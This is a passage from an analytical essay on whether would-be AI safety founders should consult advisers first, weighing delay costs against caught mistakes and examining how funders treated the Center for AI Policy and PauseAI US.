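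Lightcone Commons's rules nevertheless make an objection less powerful than it was at the LTFF in 2022. Any evaluator can recommend any organisation without the others' agreement, and each funder chooses whom to follow. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money that funders allocate through them, so they earn more by finding a good project than by warning people off someone else's. SFF works similarly. Its recommenders state how much they would value further money for each applicant, and an algorithm lets them take turns allocating it (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). A recommender who dislikes the aide's project can give it nothing, but that doesn't cancel what a more enthusiastic colleague gives.

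## What does consulting cost founders and the field?

The aide started with four months of savings. If she spends two months collecting opinions on her briefings, she has two left to give the briefings and show a funder that they work. Consulting also takes up senior people's time, favours founders who already know those people, and can weaken or end a plan that needed no changes. Grantmakers and founders have described the shortage of senior time and the value of contacts from their own experience. The loss of good projects is harder to document because hardly anyone announces a project they decided not to start.

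### Delay

No one seems to have recorded how long AI safety founders spend consulting, but two funders' timelines from 2026 show how quickly a project can get a funding decision in the meantime. Coefficient Giving's September post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes an initial $10 million grant to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman establish an institute. Staff approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation. Applicants to Astralis Foundation for work on middle powers can expect a first reply within four weeks and a final decision within eight.

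Some founders launch so soon after getting funding that a long consultation would greatly delay them. *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (keesbrinkmans, 2026) describes a team that won funding for a two-week programme in San Francisco, where people could find a co-founder for an AI safety organisation. The team decided to open a week later, although nobody had designed the programme yet, and filled it with 30 participants. A two-month consultation would have taken about eight times as long as the team took to go from funding to opening. The post appeared the day before the programme began, so we can't learn from it whether the haste did any harm.

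Most of the time in a round of consultation is spent waiting for replies. If the aide improves her slides while she waits, she loses less time than the round takes. She loses the most if she stops work because she feels she needs an answer first.

A funder can pay for the time a founder spends consulting. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for Project Tailwind, its call for founders, strongly recommends talking to people who may already be working on a problem before starting something new. It suggests using a pre-seed grant for this. These grants range from $200,000 to $2 million and usually cover 9 to 18 months of developing an idea and building a team. A founder with such a grant can spend two months asking questions without running out of money, though this still delays the project by two months.

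### Senior people's time

If applicants had talked to five people for half an hour each before submitting each of the LTFF's 878 applications in the year to March 2023, the conversations would have taken about 2,200 hours, a little more than one person's working year. Fifty advisers could have shared that work at about 44 hours each. If everyone had asked the same ten well-known people, each would have spent about five and a half working weeks giving advice.

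Grantmakers have even less time to spare. In September 2023 Ajeya Cotra was the only person at Open Philanthropy who worked mainly on grants for technical AI safety research. In a comment on Hobbhahn (2023), *There should be more AI safety orgs*, she warned that readers who followed its advice might struggle to raise money from her. She had no team yet and had put off open calls for applications because she couldn't keep up with them. She spent much of her time on existing grants and on opportunities referred by existing advisers. She also held new organisations to a higher standard than she would have applied to the same people for a career grant, partly because organisations took longer to evaluate.

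The funder, now Coefficient Giving, has since hired many more people but still names staff time as the main limit on its work. Advising founders therefore leaves grantmakers less time to assess grants. But advice can also save time if a founder learns early that another group is doing the same work and decides not to submit a long proposal.

The shortage depends partly on how a funder organises its decisions. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 with about one full-time staff member, and can complete a grant in days. Because its grantmakers decide independently, applicants don't all have to wait for the same expert.

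### Founders without contacts

Ryan Kidd co-directs MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers by pairing them with mentors. In *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd recalled a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, held in the winter of 2021–22. Without that workshop, Kidd would probably have struggled to make the connections and good impressions that helped MATS grow. Grantmakers often visit shared offices such as Constellation and LISA, so founders who work there can meet them over lunch, while other founders have to email them and hope for a reply.

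One commenter on Hobbhahn's post had led a team in industry and then worked on AI safety alone for a year and a half. After being rejected by many organisations, the commenter described this work, linked to a talk and asked for collaborators. The commenter later added that the post had led to a good position. This is only one case, but more people knew about the commenter's skills by then, though the skills themselves had not changed.

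Open invitations don't fully solve this problem. The team that keesbrinkmans described posted its programme everywhere it could and got five sign-ups in the first two days, three of them spam. Emails to selected people worked much better and brought in the most capable participants. That was a sensible way to fill 30 places in a week, but it could only reach people somebody had already noticed. Coefficient Giving uses both methods for Project Tailwind, combining a public call with talent scouts and a bounty for referring successful founders. It doesn't expect to answer every submission.

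Some help that founders used to get through contacts is now public. In April 2026 the resource site AISafety.com added a page for founders. Robertson, Elverlin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Resources for starting and growing an AI safety org* that the idea came largely from Kidd, who kept sending the same resources to potential founders. A May 2026 copy of the page, the *Founder Toolkit*, lists eight incubators, about ten investors and several fiscal sponsors, which are established organisations that handle money and administration for a project. It also links to a list of ten projects that Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, wanted people to take on. Founders might once have learned of these ideas only by meeting him.

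The aide still can't look up the committee's bad experience with an earlier group, or learn from a list whether her plan is any good. AISafety.com also lists advisers who offer guidance calls, whom she could ask. Published accounts of failure would help too. An older list, *ai safety and entrepreneurship*, includes Ronak Mehta's May 2026 post-mortem of a venture called Coordinal.

### Status and understanding

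In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd mainly argues that the field gives researchers more prestige than founders and field-builders (people who set up training programmes and other support). Researchers often get higher pay and better access to offices and advisers, so a talented newcomer has good reason to do research rather than found something. Kidd also says that grantmakers have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations, which made founding one feel out of step with the field. Applications to mentor at MATS were growing 1.5-fold a year, while the number of researchers at work was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would more than triple in three years and the number of researchers would not quite double.

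If Kidd is right, the difference in status makes consulting more discouraging. The aide would be asking higher-status people about work that the field ranks below their own. She could easily take a lukewarm reply as a judgement on her career choice.

Kidd admitted that many of the post's claims lacked support and disclosed an interest as a founder. The MATS figures show a shortage of places, but they don't show that status caused it. Testing the claim about status would require asking people who had considered founding an organisation why they chose something else.

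A commenter with long experience of selecting applicants for the LTFF wanted more people to found organisations but thought Kidd's arguments were weak. The commenter thought the best organisations came from people who also wrote a lot and developed a good model of the problems they were working on. AI safety has no market to show a founder that her work is useless, so she needs to understand the whole situation herself. The commenter wanted would-be founders to demonstrate this understanding in public writing, or at least to spend a long time with a mentor who had done so. Otherwise, the commenter expected, encouraging young people to start something would mostly produce firms that sell training environments to large AI companies, which would probably make matters worse.

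Kidd agreed that founders should work on their ideas with other people at length, but thought they could do this without publishing research. Kidd also knew of only two firms of the kind the commenter feared, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety. The commenter replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more such firms would appear within a year or two.

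The commenter is right that understanding matters more in a field with so little feedback, and Kidd's count isn't evidence against this, because an organisation can promote AI safety and still achieve nothing. But this requirement takes much longer to meet than the consultation norm. The aide can talk to ten people in a few weeks, while developing and publishing a view of the field might take her a year or more. If she found a partner who already had such a view, she could contribute her knowledge of legislatures and start sooner.

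Hobbhahn had made a related case in September 2023, soon after co-founding the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. He thought it was normally much smarter to join an existing organisation, get mentorship and build something new from inside, but that existing organisations were turning away too many people who could contribute. He estimated that there were 2 to 20 times as many capable candidates as places, depending on where one set the bar, and admitted that he had no solid method for the estimate. He thought the field would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, since many of their staff would otherwise have had no place in it.

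One commenter replying to Hobbhahn objected that more independent organisations would mean more leaks of dangerous information and more exposure to the unilateralist's curse. The commenter preferred new teams to work under the full control of existing organisations. That would end uncoordinated launches but give a few directors a veto over every new team.

Some of Hobbhahn's post is out of date. He was unsure how much money was available, but the largest funder now searches for founders. His advice about joining an existing organisation is less dated. Coefficient still tells founders in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that some projects fit better inside an existing organisation, which may have the relationships, reputation or expertise they need, and it invites proposals for new teams within such organisations.

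### Plans that please the advisers

Kidd and the LTFF commenter also disagreed about what happens when many people compete for approval. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3% of first-stage applicants in summer 2025, and Kidd said measures of participants' technical ability had risen throughout. The commenter thought that participants had become worse at explaining why AI might threaten human existence, and that fiercer competition gave applicants more reason to learn to impress the selectors.

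A founder who consults may be similarly tempted to please every adviser. Suppose one adviser dislikes the aide's slide on human extinction and another wants her to visit only offices that are already sympathetic. Each request is reasonable, and if she grants both, her advisers will respond more warmly in the next round. But she will end up giving an inoffensive talk to people who already agree with her, and a plan that nobody objects to may no longer be worth carrying out.

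Braun (2026), in *Dan Braun's Shortform*, described a similar pressure on research. Braun wished the typical AI safety researcher would choose much more ambitious problems, but said job and funding incentives discouraged this. Buck Shlegeris, one of the founders on Kidd's list, was less sure that ambition deserved praise in general. Shlegeris was glad people had done some ambitious work, but thought research into the inner workings of AI models had probably been bad for the field, because it took people away from other work and its air of ambition made the research worse.

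If Shlegeris is right about that case, advisers who talked researchers into a more modest project helped them. The claim that consulting makes plans timid is plausible but untested. Neither writer measured how often advice improves a plan and how often it only makes the plan safer to approve. Someone could begin to find out by comparing founders' first drafts with what they eventually launched.

### Careful founders who stop

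80,000 Hours feared that careful people would be discouraged, and the forum organiser who dropped a project over unconvincing worries is one documented case. According to Kidd, people who take catastrophic risks from AI seriously tend to be sceptical and risk-averse, unlike the people who usually start organisations, which is a reason to expect more such cases. By contrast, participants in experiments by Lewis and colleagues were generally not cautious enough, but none of them had sought advice on how to avoid doing harm.

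Suppose 100 people want to start projects. Fifty are careful, and 10% of their plans are harmful. The other fifty are bold, and 40% of their plans are harmful. If nobody consults, 25 harmful projects and 75 good ones go ahead. If only the careful founders consult, and their advisers stop every harmful plan and no good ones, 20 harmful projects still go ahead. Better advisers can't lower that number, because all 20 belong to bold founders who didn't consult anyone.

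Poor advice could do much more damage than that. If half of the careful founders gave up, whether or not their plans were good, the field would lose 22 or 23 good projects and avoid two or three harmful ones. Real advisers presumably do better, though nobody knows by how much. The example also assumes that bolder founders tend to have worse plans, which seems likely but no one has shown. Without that assumption, consultation could prevent more of the harm, though still only among people who consult.

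### Short forecasts and the price of waiting

A two-month wait matters more if the project has little time left to be useful. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its forecasts earlier twice this year. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that its member Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

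Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a larger change in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. A superhuman AI researcher is, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. Their main new evidence was an estimate by the testing group METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Their simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the conclusion.

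In 2023 Hobbhahn assumed a date of 2033 or earlier, and contrasted it with Cotra's estimate of about 2040 for AI that would transform society. These are different milestones, but a founder can use any of them as a rough deadline. If a founder starts in December 2026, two months is about 1% of the time until 2040 and 15% of the time until the end of 2027. Waiting can do even more harm when there is a fixed date. If the aide's committee votes on an AI bill in six weeks, a two-month consultation leaves her no chance to influence that vote.

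On the other hand, a founder who makes a mistake in a hurry also has less time to repair it. Suppose a clumsy briefing makes several offices unwilling to meet with anyone in the field, and regaining their trust takes a year. If the important decisions are ten years away, the field still has nine years to work with those offices, but if the decisions are only a year away, it has no time left.

### How much harm must two months of advice prevent?

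A rough calculation can account for both effects. Suppose the aide's briefings would do the same amount of good every month until a certain date, and none afterwards. A serious mistake would do three times as much harm per month as the briefings do good, until someone repairs it or that date arrives. If consulting reveals the mistake, the aide avoids it without giving up anything else.

Waiting two months loses her two months' worth of good. With 13 months left until the end of 2027, a permanent mistake would lose 3 × 13 = 39 months' worth. Consulting breaks even if it has a 2/39 chance, or about 5%, of catching such a mistake. The table gives the break-even chance for other dates, and for a mistake that the field could repair in a year.

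| Date after which the briefings do no good | Share of the work lost by waiting | Break-even chance, permanent mistake | Break-even chance, mistake repaired in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 15% | 5.1% | 5.6% |
| Mid-2028 | 11% | 3.5% | 5.6% |
| Start of 2033 | 3% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Start of 2040 | 1% | 0.4% | 5.6% |

Short forecasts raise the break-even chance a good deal for permanent mistakes, because they leave less time for the mistake to do damage. They don't change it for mistakes that take a year to repair, because the aide is comparing two months of lost work with a year of damage whichever date she believes. With only 13 months left, the two kinds of mistake are almost equally bad. A founder who cites short forecasts as a reason to skip consultation should say which kind of mistake she means.

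Whether consulting has at least a 5% chance of revealing a serious mistake depends on guesses that advisers dispute. If one plan in ten contains a serious mistake and advisers reveal half of these mistakes, the chance is exactly 5%, and the aide would be close to indifferent on the shortest forecast. Someone who thinks half of all plans contain one would put the chance at 25% and tell her to wait. If a serious mistake did only as much harm per month as the briefings do good, the break-even chance would triple to about 15%.

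She could also consult for two weeks instead of two months. Two weeks would be worth the delay if it had at least about a 1.3% chance of catching a permanent mistake before the end of 2027. If the first two weeks of replies gave her a 4% chance and the next six weeks would add one percentage point, the first two weeks would be well worth the wait. The next six would need to add almost four points to justify the extra delay, so she should start the briefings after two weeks.

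## Have dissenting and unconventional proposals had a fair hearing?

Even two weeks of advice won't help the aide much if her advisers don't take her kind of project seriously. Most of them have spent their careers on research, and she wants to talk to politicians. Other founders with political plans have complained that funders and senior figures in AI safety dismissed them without really listening.

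A refusal alone doesn't prove them right. The LTFF turned away about 70% of applications in the year to March 2023, and some of those proposals were surely bad. Most published accounts also come from rejected applicants, who know only part of what happened and have a reason to be angry, while successful applicants seldom write about how casually someone approved them. It makes more sense to judge a hearing by how people reached the decision. Five tests are useful for this:

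1. Known criteria: the founder can find out beforehand what the judges are looking for.
2. Answerable reasons: the objections are specific enough for her to fix the problem or show that there isn't one.
3. A chance to reply: she can respond before the decision is final, or ask someone to look at it again.
4. A judge without a stake: neither the judges nor the people they consult stand to gain from the answer.
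5. Another place to apply: she can take the plan to somebody who will form a separate opinion.

The LTFF told the 2022 policy applicants that it had objections it couldn't describe, so they got no reasons they could answer and no chance to reply. A funder can fail several of these tests and still make a good decision, or follow a careful process and make a bad one.

### The rise and fall of the Center for AI Policy

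The Center for AI Policy (CAIP) started in 2023 with money from Lightspeed Grants and private donors, and lobbied the US Congress for laws against catastrophic risks from AI. Its model bill would have required independent audits of the most advanced AI systems and let a small government office block any system whose audit it found inadequate. Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director, told the organisation's story in *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a seven-post series from 2025.

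By Green-Lowe's count, CAIP held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years. Three offices accepted its edits to their draft bills, though Congress passed none of those bills. CAIP raised money easily at first. In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call, and Green-Lowe spent about 80 hours recruiting each new employee but about one hour raising that person's salary. By January 2025 he had a team of ten, which cost about $1.6 million a year.

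Then CAIP's income fell by more than half. Eight funders and donors refused to help, among them Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic and the LTFF. In May the organisation had about $150,000 left, enough to last only until the end of the month, and by June it had stopped operating.

CAIP owed its growth to funding it received after a half-hour video call, so it benefited from the same informality that Green-Lowe later criticised. His criticism may still be right, because a founder who doesn't learn why a donor gave money can't tell what would make the donor stop, and CAIP hired people on the assumption that the money would continue.

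### What the funders told CAIP

Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance lists six criteria: a plausible account of how the project would reduce catastrophic risk, the applicant's record, strategic judgement, awareness of what could go wrong, value for money, and suitable scale. Staff weigh these "holistically", with no fixed weights. Applicants could choose from six main subject areas, such as law and policy development, but lobbying was not one of them. Green-Lowe could therefore find out roughly what mattered, but not how staff would rate a lobbying group against a think tank.

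After months of correspondence, Open Philanthropy told him that it admired CAIP's thinking on policy and that CAIP's lobbying record was better than staff had first thought. But staff still had doubts about CAIP's political skill, and thought it was better at developing policy and educating people than at lobbying. They also held 501(c)(4)s like CAIP, American non-profits that can lobby much more freely than ordinary charities, to an especially high standard. Gifts to these groups aren't tax-deductible, so there is less money for them, and by then several other groups were competing for it.

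Green-Lowe complained that this email contained no scores or benchmarks and ignored half of the published criteria. His complaint was a little harsh, since a doubt about CAIP's political skill is at least a criticism specific to CAIP. But he couldn't tell which meetings or bills had caused the doubt, and by the time he heard about it, Open Philanthropy had already decided.

Longview told him less. It said it thought CAIP was doing good work, but after investigating several other groups and talking to its most reliable donors, it had found more promising uses for the donors' money. That may have been true, but an applicant can't respond to a comparison with groups she can't identify.

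The LTFF had sent a standard rejection in March 2024, saying it had too many applications to give feedback. Green-Lowe then asked individual managers for feedback. One, who had worked at CAIP until that February, thought political advocacy was generally unpromising and CAIP's results were disappointing. He repeatedly offered to write down his objections but never did. Another manager said he didn't know enough about CAIP to have a strong view.

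In April 2025, a third manager was more specific. He worried that CAIP was confusing the public by conflating unreliable software with AI that might kill everyone, and that it would water down its message to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed him to three recent articles in which CAIP had written openly about extinction, but got no direct response to them. This was probably the most answerable objection Green-Lowe heard, and he heard it 13 months after the rejection.

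SFF, which had supported CAIP earlier, gave it a better chance to reply. Its recommenders sent anonymous comments and allowed one round of follow-up questions. One said that stronger American policy groups had used up the available money. Another, who was not a Washington insider, admitted to "mainly deferring to what DC people told me". Green-Lowe could question this recommender but not the people whose opinion had counted, and he didn't know who they were.

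Others had similar experiences with Open Philanthropy. A senior director at the Brookings Institution, with more than 15 years in public advocacy, proposed a communications project on AI safety and negotiated for several weeks before the funder refused without giving detailed reasons. Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, regretted missing the chance to respond to the funder's uncertainties.

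### Was CAIP simply a weaker applicant?

A former CAIP employee who also wanted more money for advocacy believed, when they began writing about the closure, that funders were broadly against such work. They changed their mind after talking to people who knew the funding world, several of whom blamed CAIP's own shortcomings. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and lacked technical expertise, and two founding members had left early after disagreements about direction.

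The employee concluded that most funders were willing to support advocacy but held it to too high a standard. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large contribution to another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. The employee also knew of no funder that had refused CAIP without at least a brief evaluation. This weakens the charge that funders never considered the idea.

But it makes the thin explanations harder to defend. None of the refusals that Green-Lowe published mentions hiring or staff turnover. If those were the real reasons, funders could have told him in one sentence, and he could have acted on it. No one told the employee that CAIP had done more harm than good either, so funders had less need for secrecy than they would with a dangerous project. They may have wanted to spare Green-Lowe's feelings, or to protect a former colleague who had spoken in confidence.

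### Would a scoring sheet have been fairer?

Green-Lowe had earlier spent five years at HomeBase, which ran grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties a year. Judges scored applications against a written scoring sheet. A housing programme could earn up to eight points for supplying as many apartments as it had promised, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent panels rated criteria that could not be counted, and HomeBase published the final scores. He wanted AI safety funders to do something similar, though he would let them overrule a score if they explained why.

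One grantmaker objected that applicants would game fixed targets. If a funder counted meetings with Congress, an advocacy group could book hundreds with staff who had no influence. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of meetings. He added that food inspectors give restaurants their checklist in advance, but restaurants still can't easily fake a clean kitchen.

Shelters and restaurants are easy cases, though. A shelter bed is useful the night someone sleeps in it, but a meeting with congressional staff is useful only if it eventually affects a law. Green-Lowe wrote that Congress might do nothing for years however well CAIP lobbied. A points system would have had to reward something in the meantime, and CAIP had more meetings than anything else.

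Funders can make their criteria known without making them numerical. A funder could have told CAIP in 2024 that it cared most about amendments to important bills, or about whether senior staff asked for CAIP's advice. Green-Lowe could then have planned for that, or said he couldn't do it on the budget. He thought that if he had known what donors expected, there was a good chance he would have turned down the work, saving them about $2 million.

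The LTFF manager who had worried about CAIP's message replied that no functional fund in the world had formal criteria. That is wrong, since Green-Lowe could point to several foundations' published scoring sheets. The manager's better argument was that the LTFF deliberately employed people with different principles. Managers scored each application from −5 to +5 and funded it if the average was high enough, but each manager decided what the scores meant. This variety helps an unusual proposal only if several managers read it, and by 2023 that was no longer the default.

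Explaining decisions also takes time. Open Philanthropy did not plan to give feedback on most first-stage applications, and it asked people to spend no more than an hour writing them. That seems fair for an hour's work, but an applicant who has answered questions for months has a better claim to a page explaining the decision.

Green-Lowe thought funders that lacked the time should hire more people. He calculated that about half a percent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance would pay for two employees to write criteria and explain them. Habryka replied that very few capable people wanted to be full-time grantmakers. He said part-timers take just as long to vet, and each does only about a quarter of a full-time employee's work.

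Grantmakers are still scarce. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says new hires would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. At Coefficient's average grant size in 2025, that is about 17 grants. If another 17 applicants were rejected at the final stage, a grantmaker could write each of them a page of feedback in a few days a year. The shortage explains why most applicants hear nothing, but it does less to justify telling finalists so little.

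### Green-Lowe's survey of grantmakers

Green-Lowe suspected that funders preferred research because most of them had been researchers. To test this, he went through the public biographies and LinkedIn profiles of people who worked on AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the LTFF and SFF. He defined an advocacy expert as someone with several years of full-time experience in politics or government, including some work persuading people to adopt a political position.

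He found one clear expert and five uncertain cases, each of which he counted as half an expert and half a researcher. He counted ten more people with minor political experience, such as internships, as 15% of an expert each, which brought the total to the equivalent of five experts. For researchers, he counted 15 people with mainly academic-style backgrounds, plus half each for the five uncertain cases and three people with minor political experience, for a total of 19.

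The result depends a good deal on the five uncertain cases, some of which were jobs that Longview had yet to fill.

| How the five uncertain cases count | Advocacy experts | Researchers | Researchers per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half and half, as Green-Lowe did | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| All as advocacy experts | 7.5 | 16.5 | 2.2 |
| All as researchers | 2.5 | 21.5 | 8.6 |

Researchers outnumber advocates by any count. Green-Lowe also found nobody in these AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation, although Longview employed someone who had made grants in nuclear security for a decade. Funders could correct his draft before publication, and several did, so his basic findings are probably right.

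His explanation for it is less well supported. He estimated that the field had about three researchers for every advocate working on American AI policy, which is close to the ratio among grantmakers. Former researchers may fund what they understand best. But funders may also hire researchers and support research because they think it matters more, or because few good advocacy groups apply. Green-Lowe ruled out these other reasons using his own arguments for advocacy, which a sceptical grantmaker wouldn't accept. A better test would compare how grantmakers with political backgrounds and those with research backgrounds score the same proposals without knowing who had applied.

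A research background is also not a stake in the sense of the fourth test, because a former researcher, unlike a rival lobbyist whom a funder might consult, gains nothing personally when a lobbying group closes. Green-Lowe had heard that some of the funders' outside policy advisers were in their first year or so in Washington, often on congressional fellowships. These advisers had no obvious stake, but they may not have known much more than the grantmaker did.

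Open Philanthropy hired a political expert in April 2025, shortly after it turned CAIP down. That should make its later reviews of proposals better informed. It may not make them more favorable to lobbying groups, since someone with long experience of Congress might have judged CAIP more harshly than any researcher.

### What do eight refusals prove?

When CAIP asked the public for money in May 2025, one LessWrong commenter urged caution. The commenter pointed out that other major funders had already declined to fund it, and that funders often have private information they would rather not publish. An individual donor who steps in at that point may be funding a project that better-informed people know to be weak. Another reader donated $10,000 after thinking about it overnight.

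The strength of the warning depends on whether the eight funders refused independently. Suppose each funder was as accurate as one of the aide's hypothetical advisers and refused only because the project looked bad. Eight independent refusals would then be more than 600,000 times as likely for a bad project as for a good one. If all eight funders relied on one informant, the refusals would be only about five times as likely for a bad project. They would be even weaker evidence if some funders refused because they had run out of money, as Longview's reply suggests.

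Opinions about applicants do seem to have spread by word of mouth. Some donors told Green-Lowe that they had heard from third parties that CAIP wasn't worth funding. Kagan, writing about her time at the LTFF, said that managers relied heavily on personal networks and deferred to other people's impressions of applicants, which made known applicants much more likely to get money. She was one of the few fund managers with a policy background, and she wasn't complaining about a rejected application of her own, so her account is stronger evidence than another one from a rejected applicant.

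Small donors defer too. *Where I Am Donating in 2024* is one donor's own assessment of AI policy groups. The donor would not fund the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose fellowship Open Philanthropy had named as an example of the work it supports. One commenter held roughly the opposite opinions of the groups, but admitted that those opinions were "largely deference-based". After reading the assessment, the commenter planned to think more independently, or at least to raise some of the donor's points with the people they deferred to. Relying on others is reasonable for a busy person, but it means that a founder may need to persuade the people a donor defers to, without knowing who they are.

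CAIP applied to plenty of other funders, but it is less clear whether it ever got a second opinion. Outsiders can't easily check the fifth test, because only the funders know whom they asked.

### Campaigns to pause AI

The PauseAI movement wants an international agreement to stop building the most powerful AI systems until people know how to keep them safe. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which had three employees and a yearly budget of about $440,000 in late 2025. She had spent a decade as an organiser in effective altruism and had worked at one of its research groups, so she was already familiar to the people she was asking for support.

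In 2024 Elmore wrote in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election* that Open Philanthropy would not fund the group "for political reasons". A year later, in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that Open Philanthropy had given her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause, and accused it of lying to her to serve Anthropic's interests. She didn't say what the reasons were, so readers can't judge them, and she offered no evidence that it had lied.

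The suspicion of a stake has some basis. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president. A commenter discussing CAIP's closure thought such ties might subtly affect which opinions seem sensible inside an organisation, but considered the leaders sincere. Money can't be the whole explanation, though. Jaan Tallinn is also thought to be heavily exposed to the AI industry, and SFF, which he funds, supported CAIP and made several early grants to PauseAI US. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists speed limits and off-switches for AI among his priorities. Yet SFF gave PauseAI US nothing in its main 2024 round, and the group nearly ran out of money.

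In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser, a grantmaker speaking for himself and not for Open Philanthropy, wrote that his own impression was that superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) would probably kill or severely disempower everyone if anyone built it under conditions close to today's. He was less certain once he took other people's views into account. He wanted those who were surer than he was to make their case publicly, loudly and repeatedly, because he saw the lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

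But he thought public argument could be only a small part of the work. He credited most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and companies' own safety policies, to dozens of people who had worked for years mostly out of sight. This suggests that he and Elmore agree about much of the danger but disagree about what a campaign can achieve. A funder can decline to support a campaign because they doubt it would achieve enough, without having been captured by an AI company.

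Muehlhauser posted a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had publicly criticised AI companies, to counter the idea that Open Philanthropy shielded those companies. After a reader questioned several names, he removed two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The shortened list is still some evidence that grantees could speak freely, though criticising a company is much milder than campaigning to halt its work.

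Muehlhauser was also fairly open about one political limit. Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants, had said that it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre work on AI policy. Muehlhauser said other donors had millions of dollars for such work and that good projects were scarcer than money. A critic replied that Good Ventures still supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, but Muehlhauser denied this. Donors are entitled to set such limits, but applicants need to know about them before spending months on a proposal. A pause campaigner who hears only "political reasons" can't tell whether the problem is her message, her tactics or the donor's reputation.

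The wider community gave PauseAI a more mixed reception than Elmore's post suggests. In the 2024 donation election, where EA Forum users voted on how to divide a fund, her group ranked well but just missed a payout. She had answered many demanding questions, and some readers donated separately because of her answers. A commenter noted that many of her posts had been popular on the forum. Elmore replied that the hostility came from a core of people in the San Francisco Bay Area who worked in the field full-time, and that younger and less involved members liked the idea of a pause. If so, a forum vote measures the wrong group, because the advisers and grantmakers belong to that core.

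She made a stronger point when she wrote that effective altruists had stayed away from her protests and then cited the small turnout as a reason to dismiss the strategy. Similarly, a group that nobody funds can end up with a thin track record, which gives the next funder a reason to refuse.

An exchange below Elmore's post shows how a chance to reply can matter. A commenter had criticised PauseAI over an incident in which protesters interrupted a talk and called the head of an effective altruist organisation a murderer. After checking with a friend, the commenter apologised and removed the passage, because the protesters were from a different group, Stop AI. Elmore explained that she had expelled Stop AI's founders from PauseAI because they wanted to do illegal and disruptive things. The mistake was corrected quickly because the commenter made it in public. If a grantmaker had received the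 same story in a confidential email, Elmore might never have learned why her application failed.

Elmore was not fully open to debate either. She wrote that she had already beaten her critics in argument and no longer thought it worth her time to convince them. One commenter asked what PauseAI had achieved and at what cost, a question any funder would have to ask. Another, who had worked with her team on contacting Congress, thought the post was so hostile that it would drive away sympathisers. Several readers, however, thought its bluntness was overdue.

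Opinion may be shifting as more people see the campaign at first hand. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* describes a gathering where supporters made signs, trained in lobbying and protested. The attendee who wrote it found PauseAI's strategy, including its commitment to nonviolence, more reasonable than expected and came away more supportive. People who attend such an event are probably open to persuasion, so this is weak evidence about the wider field, but it suggests that some of the earlier scepticism came from misunderstanding the group.

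The campaigns have also found their own funders. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a grant of $200,000, nearly half of the group's budget for the previous year. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and Elmore has said it also supports PauseAI's global organisation. PauseAI US therefore passes the fifth test more clearly than CAIP did, because it could turn to a funder that had formed its own view of a pause before most others had considered one.

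This evidence does not establish whether the campaigns work. Green-Lowe, who wanted more advocacy of every kind, reported that proposing a pause to congressional staff mostly led to blank stares and a quick end to the meeting. PauseAI US reports more than 100 meetings with policymakers. In Britain, three constituents who lobbied their member of parliament in a PauseAI campaign expected a ten-minute meeting and got 45 minutes, but the member did not promise to sign the campaign's letter.

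### Do expert reviewers mark down novel ideas?

Individual cases can't show whether reviewers are harder on unusual proposals, because nobody knows what score the proposal deserved. Two experiments on medical research grants provide better evidence. In the first, published in 2016 as *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues ran a real grant competition at a leading research university. They randomly assigned 142 expert reviewers to 150 proposals and collected 2,130 evaluations. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of subject keywords had not appeared together in earlier medical papers.

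Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. In an earlier version of the paper, Boudreau and colleagues estimated the penalty at 4.5 percentile places for each standard deviation of novelty. This modest penalty can matter near a cut-off. If a fund accepts the top 30% of proposals, one standard deviation of novelty would drop a proposal from the 72nd percentile to between the 67th and 68th, and it would not be funded. Doubts about feasibility explained only a minority of the penalty.

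Reviewers were also harsher on proposals close to their own speciality. This may be because experts see more flaws in work they know well; the pattern didn't fit the idea that they were protecting their private interests. If a funder asks the one person who already briefs Congress to assess the aide's plan, that person may therefore judge it more harshly than a more distant expert would, even with no wish to keep her out.

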